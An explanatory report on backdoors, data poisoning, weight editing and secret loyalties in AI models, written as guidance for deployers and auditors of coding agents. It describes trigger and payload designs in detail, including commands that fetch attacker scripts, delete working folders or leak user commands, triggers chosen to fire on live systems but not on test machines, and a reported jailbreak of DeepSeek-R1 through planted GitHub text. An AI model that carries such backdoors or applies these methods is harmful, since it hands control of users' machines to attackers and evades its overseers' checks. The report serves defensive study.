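# Protecting deployed AI systems against hidden functionality and backdoors: documentation, visibility and the limits of inspection

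## What hidden functionality is, and why a trained model can contain it

Hidden functionality is anything an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do that its documentation does not declare and its users do not know about. Someone may have planted it, or it may have arisen by accident during training. It matters most to whoever decides whether to deploy a model, because a model with an unwelcome hidden function can pass ordinary tests and work well for months. Security engineers have dealt with hidden functions in conventional software for decades, but trained models make the problem harder because nobody writes their behaviour down as instructions that a reviewer could read.

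### How a model gets its behaviour

In an ordinary program, a developer writes explicit rules. The behaviour of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, comes from its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and computes a measure of the error, called the loss. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later rounds of training use chosen examples of good answers, or reward successful ones. The developer picks the data, the loss and the architecture (the fixed layout of the calculation), but never sets the individual weights by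 hand.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) represents a model with *p* weights as a single point θ in a *p*-dimensional space, which the architecture turns into a function f_θ from inputs to outputs. Weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on every possible input, as Atkinson notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024). So anything the model itself has learned to do, hidden or not, is already in the model file.

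Training only reduces the loss on the training examples, and testing only covers the inputs that the testers thought of. Two models can give identical answers on every input in a test set and differ on one phrase outside it. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^50 possible strings of ten fragments, which is too many for any test programme to cover.

An alternative to testing a model is to read its weights, which became possible in 2026 for very small networks. Researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, could describe what small networks do from their raw weights. At the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended this work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Two AI models each translated a game-playing network of 20,486 weights back into ordinary program code, and the code chose the same move as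 the network in all 49,189 game states the team tried. But Astra had written that network itself, as a sort of compiled program with only 815 nonzero weights, whereas ordinary training leaves nearly every weight in use. On networks that the team had trained on new games, Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits the mole in a whack-a-mole game.

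The same team also told Astra that one of two language models, each with 190 million weights, was poisoned, and asked which. Astra picked the right one in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. It was right in 7 of 10 runs when the poison was added in a final round of extra training, a result that could be luck. It never found the phrase that triggered the bad behaviour or said what the behaviour was. It did no better than chance at telling a harmless adapter (a small set of added weights that modifies a model) from one with a backdoor.

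Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found a similar boundary. Using analysis programs and at most 50 runs of each network, Astra solved all 448 of their problems in which the weights alone fix the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data. A newer version of Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so the boundary is moving. Size is the other obstacle. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports a result by Liu and Yang that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. DeepSeek-R1, a model discussed below, has 671 billion. It is therefore too strong to say that nobody can read the weights of any network, but nobody can still read the weights of a full-sized model well enough to tell a buyer what it will do that its maker has not mentioned.

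### Thompson's compiler

Readable code would not rule out hidden functionality either. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed this with a compiler, which translates the source code people write into the binary code a machine runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, first altered the C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login command and mistranslated it. The resulting login program accepted both the user's real password and a second one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this change quickly.

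Thompson then added a second alteration, which recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both alterations into the new binary. After compiling this version once and installing it as the official compiler, the attacker can delete both alterations from the source. From then on, clean source code produces a corrupted compiler, which in turn produces a corrupted login command, "with no trace in source anywhere".

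The trick works because a compiler's binary can retain information that its source code no longer contains. Thompson's harmless example is the code for a vertical tab. A programmer writes into the compiler's source that this character is number 11, compiles it, and can then remove the number from the source because the binary retains it. Thompson remarked that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

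Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against code from people one cannot trust. This slightly overstates what his example shows, because anyone able to analyse the binary could still find the corruption there. Programmers later devised a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds the compiler with a second, independent one and compares the results. The blog page *Ken Thompson* (2016) mentions that work and real malware that spread through compilers in 2009 and 2015. For a trained model, the training data and training code roughly correspond to the source, and the weights correspond to the binary. A reviewer can read all the training data and still not know what the weights do with it.

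### Backdoors, triggers and secret loyalties

A backdoor is hidden functionality that someone added on purpose and that stays inactive until a particular input appears. That input is the trigger, and the system's response is the payload. In Thompson's compiler, the source code of the login command is one trigger, and the compiler's mistranslation of that code is the payload.

In a language model the trigger may be an everyday phrase, a random string of letters or a combination of conditions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a hypothetical coding model that writes flawed code only when it meets both signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular organisation, so the developer's own tests never set it off. The trigger can also come from hardware. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) covers a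 demonstration in which tiny differences in how chips round numbers activate the backdoor. The payload can be an answer or an action. In a Microsoft demonstration that Pogorelec describes in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), an AI agent executes an attacker's command once the trigger appears.

A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, known as the principal. It need not depend on a fixed trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a secret loyalty instead gives the model only a goal, and the model works out which actions serve it in each situation. The difference is one of degree. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts loyalties by how broadly they activate,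 from one password to every conversation, and by how much freedom the model has in choosing its actions. A loyalty that activates narrowly and leaves the model little freedom is a backdoor that serves the principal. Researchers have built narrow loyalties for study, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could see only inputs and outputs mostly missed them.

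Several more familiar faults resemble hidden functionality:

- **Bug.** A bug is a failure to do properly what the system is supposed to do. Thompson pointed out that his alteration would count as a compiler bug if it were accidental, and was a Trojan horse only because it was deliberate. Intent separates a bug from a backdoor, then, but hidden functionality includes accidents, and its border with bugs is blurred. A wrong sum is a bug. A regular, undeclared pattern of behaviour under certain conditions is better treated as a hidden function, even if nobody wanted it.
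- **Bias.** A bias is a consistent tilt in a model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne consider planted political bias the least worrying kind of tampering, because an evaluator can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. An undeclared bias that users have not noticed is hidden functionality. It is not a backdoor, since it has no trigger to wait for.
- **Jailbreak.** A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets an unmodified model to break its safety rules. The weakness is in the model, but nobody put it there to be used. An attacker can, however, plant a backdoor whose payload is to switch the safety rules off, and from the outside the two may look the same.
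- **Safety refusal.** A model that declines to help build a weapon is following a policy its developer has announced. The same refusal on a subject that no published policy covers is a different matter, as the second case below illustrates.

### Two cases without a known attacker

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning log included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". But in another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", it gave a long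 comparison drawn from several searches.

The obvious possible cause was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Willison got Grok to print the prompt, which didn't mention Musk and included an instruction to use sources representing all sides. A few days later, xAI said the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that it was a product of xAI, and so had searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling the model not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

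This was hidden functionality, because no instruction called for it and users came across it by chance. They had little documentation to check, because xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's abilities and tests, according to the Associated Press story reprinted as MarketBeat's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. It was not a backdoor, as nobody has shown that anyone intended it. Whether it was a secret loyalty depends on the definition. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), require only that a model's outputs advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure, and they mention an incident of this kind. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, adds that someone must have caused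 this intentionally, which would exclude Grok. Grok fits even the looser definition poorly, since consulting a person's views is not quite the same as serving that person's interests, and the search was visible. xAI responded by changing the prompt, which protects only those who use that prompt.

The second case comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* in November 2025. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran the raw model, without the filters of DeepSeek's own app. They combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 variants of a system prompt. The details in these variants, such as the code being for a financial institution based in Tibet, had no bearing on the task. They ran each of the 6,050 prompts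 five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. A separate language model scored the security of the code. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Without any added details in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. Each variant produced 250 responses, so the comparison is between fairly small numbers of flawed programs, roughly 48 and 68. Picking out the largest of many comparisons also tends to exaggerate an effect. Still, CrowdStrike found statistically significant drops in security for several related terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. When asked for a web application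 for a Uyghur community, the model produced working pages for sign-up and administration but no login check, which left the users' data open to anybody. The same request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity taught the model to associate certain names with something negative, and that this association affected unrelated work. If so, the weaker code is accidental hidden functionality. CrowdStrike calls the names "trigger words", but they only make an already common flaw more likely, whereas a backdoor's trigger activates a payload that someone chose.

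The refusals in the same tests are harder to classify. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after drawing up a complete plan in its reasoning. This behavior may well result from deliberate content control. Whatever the motive, if the deployer's documents do not mention the refusals, the model has an undeclared function.

### Integrity

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality keeps information secret, availability keeps systems running, and integrity keeps data and systems authentic and uncorrupted. Banerjee and Aarne place backdoors and secret loyalties under integrity, which for AI they define as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. They argue that integrity has been neglected compared with the other two. Outages cost money, so companies prevent them, and the theft of model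 weights has received at least some serious study, but nobody had developed a comparable framework for tampering.

Within integrity attacks, they distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests. Subversion ranges from ideological bias through basic backdoors to sophisticated secret loyalties. They consider these loyalties the gravest long-term threat, but judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for a hidden principal.

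Banerjee and Aarne's framework needs two adjustments to cover hidden functionality. First, it concerns tampering, so it leaves out Grok's searches and DeepSeek-R1's weaker code, where no one is known to have tampered with anything. A model can have perfect integrity, meaning that every byte is what the developer released, and still do things its users would object to. Second, it deals with the most advanced models, where an attacker has to get past a large company's defences or seed the public data it collects. Banerjee and Aarne leave ordinary criminals off their list of leading suspects because they think such an attack brings little money for the effort. An attack through a small specialised model can be more worthwhile, because the model's publisher needs no break-in and could steal passwords and customer records if the model runs on a machine that holds them.

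### The running example

Suppose a software company wants an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to fix bugs and maintain its code. It has found a promising model online. A large laboratory trained the original, called the base model, and released its weights. A small outside firm then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, and published the result. The company plans to give the agent access to a terminal, where it can run commands, read files and install software.

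Four parties are involved. The *developer* is the laboratory that made the base model. The *supplier* is the firm that fine-tuned that model and published the result. The *deployer* is the company, which will bear most of the damage if something goes wrong. The *auditor* examines the model for the deployer, and may be an outside specialist or a member of the deployer's own security team. These parties know different things about the model. The supplier knows its own fine-tuning data but probably not what went into the base model. The deployer may have all the weights but none of the training data.

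Terminal access makes a backdoor more dangerous because the payload can take effect without a human reading it first. A backdoored chatbot produces bad text, which somebody may notice, but a backdoored agent could send the company's access keys to a stranger within seconds, or add a subtle flaw to code that the company later ships to its customers.

Before the agent gets its terminal, the deployer has five things to do:

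1. Demand the record: which base model this is, who changed it, with what data, and what the supplier declares it can do.
2. Check that record against the files it has actually received, since a description may be wrong, out of date or about another version.
3. Test the model's behaviour, in conditions close to the real job. CrowdStrike draws the same lesson from DeepSeek-R1, where standard benchmarks would not have included a customer in Tibet.
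4. Inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, as far as current methods allow.
5. Decide whether to use the model at all and, if so, which commands, files and network connections to keep out of its reach.

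## How backdoors enter through training data

The coding model in the running example learned from several collections of data, and the company that wants to deploy it assembled none of them. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. The attacker does not have to change the weights directly, because ordinary training on the examples changes them. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning the main route for attacks on a model's integrity, whether it happens in pretraining (the first and largest round of training) or post-training (the later rounds).

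### Why a poisoned model behaves normally

Suppose an attacker copies some clean examples, each made up of an input x and a desired output y. The attacker adds a trigger to each copied input, which gives τ(x), and replaces the desired output with the payload, π(y). Training on the mixture then minimises a sum of two parts:

L(θ) = Σ_clean ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(f_θ(τ(x)), π(y))

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, and ℓ is the loss on a single example. The second sum would be large if the model ignored the trigger, and the first would be large if it always delivered the payload. A large enough network can make both sums small by delivering the payload only when the trigger is present. Training lowers the total, so it tends to arrive at this solution. Microsoft calls this a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned, and notes that several kinds of safety training failed to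 remove such backdoors in experiments by the AI company Anthropic.

The two sums barely conflict because the first covers clean inputs and the second covers inputs containing the trigger. For the same reason, a test on clean inputs gives almost no information about the second sum. If two models differ only on inputs containing the trigger, and a share q of the test inputs contains it, the models' accuracy can differ by at most q. When the trigger is a random string, q is practically zero, and a longer test of the same kind only measures the first sum more precisely. In practice, poisoning does slightly change a model's behavior on clean inputs, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of input.

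*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how small a change to the training data can plant a backdoor, and later research on backdoors in neural networks largely builds on it. Researchers had already poisoned the training data of spam filters and intrusion detectors, but a model that simply gets worse is likely to fail its acceptance test. Gu et al. wanted a model that would be accepted by a customer who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads a finished one, and checks its accuracy on private test data.

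The best-known experiment in the BadNets paper used a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers added copies of training images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the sign, and labelled the marked stop signs as speed limits. On clean images, the system trained without these altered copies averaged 90.0% accuracy, and the backdoored one 89.3%. When the yellow square was present, the backdoored system classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the system classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

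The average hides changes in individual classes. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. Someone comparing the two systems class by class might have become suspicious, but a customer normally has no version of the model without the backdoor to compare it with.

Gu and colleagues then simulated a customer who unknowingly adapts a backdoored American model to Swedish signs. They retrained its final layers on clean Swedish images only. The new model scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from one without a backdoor. On images with the yellow square, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other model. Part of the damage therefore carried over even though the retraining used only clean data. In the running example, a backdoor in the laboratory's base model could reach the deployer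 in the same way, through a supplier who did nothing wrong.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

The attacker in *BadNets* controlled the entire training process, whereas someone who can only post text online controls a tiny fraction of a language model's training data. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe because their training sets are enormous.

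Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to be efficient, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and ran each combination of model size and document count three times. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

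The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, a larger training set doesn't make the attack much harder. If success depended on the percentage of training data poisoned, an attacker who needed 250 documents against the smallest model would need about 5,400 against the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. Developers of larger models also collect text from more places, which gives attackers more openings. Filtering is harder to rely on too, because a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents still lets 250 through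 if the attacker plants 25,000.

Researchers do not fully understand why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. It may be partly because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also found that putting many poisoned documents in the same training step made each one less effective. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

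The pattern also held for payloads other than gibberish. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger would switch the output from English to German. The team then fine-tuned a finished 8-billion-weight model, Llama 3.1, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Although this last payload is harmful, the attack took place during fine-tuning, where no further training follows the attacker's examples.

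"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned documents needed barely changes as the dataset grows, and 250 is the number for one simple payload. Gibberish was convenient because researchers can measure it without further training. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. In the language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was also small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, which is a reasonable worry but goes beyond what the experiments covered.

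A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both open points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models, the largest with 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text containing poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can rewrite that script at any time, the model needs to memorise only one fixed line.

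At a poison rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all the later training. Its strength depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. When it was a string of rare characters inserted into an unrelated task, the figure was 10.5%. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the higher figure. However, an agent that works all day in folders with the right name gives the attacker far more than 32 attempts. The attacker also needs no access to the victim's machine to use the path trigger, because the victim's own files supply it, and it worked on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents.

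In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the backdoor succeeded only 1.4% of the time, even though a tenth as many documents were enough for gibberish. A payload that runs commands therefore seems to require more poisoned documents. However, Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so their results don't establish whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters for this payload. With the path trigger, success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Nobody has published the same test on a model of commercial size.

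Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned versions of the largest model averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned version. The poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on ordinary command-line tasks.

### Who can write to the data

A finished model has usually gone through several rounds of training, with different people supplying the examples for each. Deployers can typically see little of these examples, and how much they can see varies from round to round.

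| Data | Who can write to it | What a deployer can usually see later |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Anyone who publishes pages, edits a wiki or uploads code that a crawler collects | A general description of the sources, or the name of a public collection; seldom the exact documents |
| Fine-tuning examples | The supplier, its contractors, and the publishers of any datasets it reuses | The files, if the supplier releases them; otherwise a name or a summary |
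| Feedback on answers | Paid raters, and users whose ratings the developer collects | Usually no individual ratings |
| Outputs of other models | Whoever controls the other model, its instructions or the environment it works in | Sometimes the text itself, which can look harmless |

More people can tamper with web text than with any other kind of training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of text for pretraining. Nobody carried out this attack, but the estimated 0.27% is well above the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used.

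There is one reported case of web text affecting a well-known model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 by placing malicious text in public GitHub code repositories. DeepSeek trained on the repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. In the terms used here, the trigger would be wording Pliny planted, and the payload would be disabling the safety rules.

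Banerjee and Aarne state this as fact, but the only source they cite is an account that Pliny co-wrote. To confirm it, somebody would have to show that the planted text was in DeepSeek's training data and that the model would have behaved differently without it. DeepSeek published the model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check the first point. Checking the second would require training a comparison model, or at least finding that similar wording Pliny never planted has no effect. They would also have to rule out two more ordinary explanations. The wording might have worked as a jailbreak on any version of the model, or a chatbot with web search might have read a planted page while answering rather than in training. The experiments above make the story technically plausible, but Pliny's claim remains unconfirmed.

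Nobody outside the developer, including a deployer, can determine whether the attack happened, even though a named suspect has described it publicly.

### Fine-tuning data for coding agents

Fewer people can write to a fine-tuning set than to pretraining data, but each example has more influence because the set is smaller. The examples may come from the supplier's staff, from outside contractors whom an attacker could recruit, or from public datasets. Examples for training agents are often recordings of earlier tasks, with every command and its result. An attacker who controls a web page or file that the agent reads during a recorded task may be able to plant text in the training data without access to the supplier.

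Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, addressed this part of the supply chain in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine. Minnich and two of the other contributors also worked with Northeastern University on an experimental study that appeared the same month and measured how well such an attack works.

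*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight coding model on poisoned data and publishes the result as an improvement. This is the running example with a dishonest supplier. The team used two versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, both small enough to run on a company's own hardware. The trigger was a string in something the agent reads while working, such as a file. The three payloads were to delete the working folder, to leak every command the user types, and to open the machine to remote control.

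The clean fine-tuning set held about 2,400 solved coding tasks, and the team varied the number of poisoned examples in proportion to it:

- At 10% or less, roughly 240 poisoned examples, the attack never succeeded in unfamiliar code repositories, although it sometimes worked on tasks resembling the training data.
- At 25%, it succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials in unfamiliar repositories, depending on the model and the payload.
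- At 50%, it succeeded in 84% to 95%.

The results for unfamiliar repositories are the ones that apply to the deployer, because the supplier has never seen the deployer's private code. This particular attack failed at low poisoning rates, so it is more practical for a dishonest supplier than for an outsider. The supplier can add as many poisoned examples as it likes, while an outsider who slips a few into somebody else's dataset will rarely reach a quarter of its size. The attack failed with 240 examples, close to the 250 documents that were enough to cause gibberish in pretraining, which is another reason not to treat 250 as a general threshold.

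Syros and colleagues recorded no false activations when the trigger was absent, except in one combination of model and payload, where the rate was 5%. But the poisoned fine-tuning did make the models worse at their work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. A careful customer might notice this 4.8-point drop, which is much larger than the 0.7 points of average accuracy lost by the traffic-sign system with the yellow-square backdoor. The team then briefly trained the model further, rewarding it for solving clean tasks. Its score recovered to 40.9%, and on a second benchmark it rose from 24.1% to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%. The attack still succeeded in 96.2% of trials afterwards.

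The larger model's recovery was less convincing. Its score on SWE-bench Verified stayed at about 47%, compared with 54.3% before the poisoning, mostly because it ran out of time more often. The team's remark that backdoored models can outperform the clean original holds for only some of its results. Still, a supplier could honestly advertise the smaller model's gain on the second benchmark, and it would give customers a reason to download the backdoored version.

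The backdoor also worked, though less often, in agent software not used in the poisoned training. In the larger model, it succeeded 91% of the time in Claude Code, which the team had used to produce the training examples, and 63% of the time in OpenAI's Codex. A deployer that runs the model in its own software therefore can't count on that difference for protection.

The successful models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted. When the team left this reasoning out of the poisoned examples, the success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. Defenders who read the reasoning logs might therefore detect this kind of backdoor as it activates, although the team thinks larger models may be able to act on the trigger without mentioning it first.

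### Feedback data and the outputs of other models

After fine-tuning, many developers collect judgements of which of two answers is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then train the main model to score well with it. A dishonest rater could prefer harmful answers whenever a trigger appears in the question. The reward model would then learn to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and the main model would learn to give them. Souly and colleagues cite work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr on backdoors of this kind. A deployer has little chance of tracing such a backdoor, because developers rarely release the ratings or the reward model.

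Developers also train models on text that other models have written, which is cheaper than paying people. This text can pass on hidden traits even when it contains no visibly harmful examples. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. Numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies made students more likely to give harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

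The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, and generally vanished when they came from different ones. A simplified calculation suggests why. If both start from weights θ₀ and the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ, the teacher's output on any input differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that shows how strongly each weight affects each output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. To this approximation, imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves it closer. The argument no longer holds when the two start from different base models, because the same weights then have different functions. The calculation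 gives only the direction of the change, so experiments are needed to show whether a trait becomes strong enough to notice.

These experiments studied general dispositions, so they are more relevant to secret loyalties and accidental hidden functionality than to backdoors with a fixed trigger. They also show that a deployer can learn only so much from reading the data. If the supplier in the running example had fine-tuned its model on another model's output, the supplier could hand over the complete file and an auditor could read every line without finding anything wrong. It would be more useful to know which model generated the file and whether that model shares a base model with the one the company is about to install.

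## How backdoors enter after training: edited weights, model files and surrounding software

A supplier can train a model on clean data and still deliver one with a backdoor. After training, people copy the weights, convert them to other file formats, compress them, and load them into software that adds its own instructions. Anyone who can change the files at one of these steps can change what the finished agent does, and the training data will contain no sign of it. Some of the attacks below exist only in research papers, but criminals have already used others against people who download models from Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models.

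### Direct edits to the weights

Data poisoning changes the weights through training, but someone who has the weights file can also edit them directly. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model, GPT-J-6B, to repeat one chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a demonstration. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that a similar edit can take over an agent. Their attack, Lazarus, rewrites fewer than ten neurons (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, *Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). A neuron is a small unit in the network that responds to some pattern in the text and makes certain next tokens more or less likely. Many neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them hardly changes the model's predictions. Lazarus reuses dormant neurons close to the model's output. When the trigger is present, each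 of them in turn forces one token of the payload. Otherwise they stay almost inactive.

A payload of six or seven tokens can do serious damage by fetching and running a script, as in the poisoning experiment by Hu and colleagues. The script can do anything the agent has permission to do. The trigger can be an ordinary string anywhere in the text the agent reads, such as a date, a repository name in the user's request or a server name in a command's output. An attacker can therefore target one company, or have the backdoor activate on live systems but not on test machines.

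The team tested three open-weight models: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which Nvidia built for terminal work, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. In the Nemotron model, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. After they adjusted the edit on 23 example sessions, the model produced the payload in at least 98.8% of test sessions containing the trigger. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack. With six edited neurons, the success rate was 51.0% after 23 examples and 83.7% after 2,393.

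The researchers never saw the payload in a session without the trigger. For the Nemotron model, they checked more than 2,000 such sessions for each kind of trigger, so the true misfire rate could still be as high as about one in 700. They took most of these measurements by checking whether the model's predictions on recorded sessions contained the whole payload, a harmless command, which is a less direct test than letting an agent run freely.

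An attacker may also not know which agent software the victim uses, and each program expects commands in its own format. Zeng and colleagues tested a single edit of Qwen3.6-27B with three agent programs. The edited model produced the correct command in 74.8% and 26.2% of cases with the two programs whose sessions they had used to prepare the edit, and in 40.0% with a third whose format they had left out of that preparation.

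Benchmark scores gave little sign of the backdoor. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B had per-attempt solve rates 0 to 4.2 percentage points lower than the original's. On Terminal-Bench, which measures work at a command line, the score fell from 46.6% to 42.0%. This drop could easily be chance, since it is the difference between 41 and 37 solved tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each. The study's description of the backdoor as both reliable and "invisible to benchmarks" combines results from different models, because these benchmark results are for Qwen3.6-27B and the highest attack success rates are for the Nemotron model.

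The edits leave traces, because a rewritten neuron tends to have weights of unusual size compared with its neighbours. The team built a detector by combining the features that AI agents relied on when examining edited models with features that follow from the design of the attack. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models that were not used to build it (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The detector did not need the original weights, although comparing a model with them is more reliable when a deployer has them. All the edited models were Lazarus versions of the same three base models, so the detector might do much worse against another kind of edit.

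Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI models to inspect each file. GPT-6 Astra identified 72.8% of the 114 edited models. It wrongly flagged one of the 103 clean models and reached no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56.1% of the edited models and classified 47 of them as clean. Astra did far better here than on the trained-in backdoors that Goworek and colleagues gave it, probably because Lazarus changes a few neurons instead of spreading its changes over the whole network.

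Editing weights also takes less expertise than it used to. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came up with the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026, and the researchers then spent months developing and testing it. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study from Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which AI agents did most of the work. Once told what the backdoor should do, the agents chose which weights to change and designed a trigger that people cannot see in an image. They put backdoors in five models that interpret images, including some that websites use for content moderation. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and the most successful ones worked every time.

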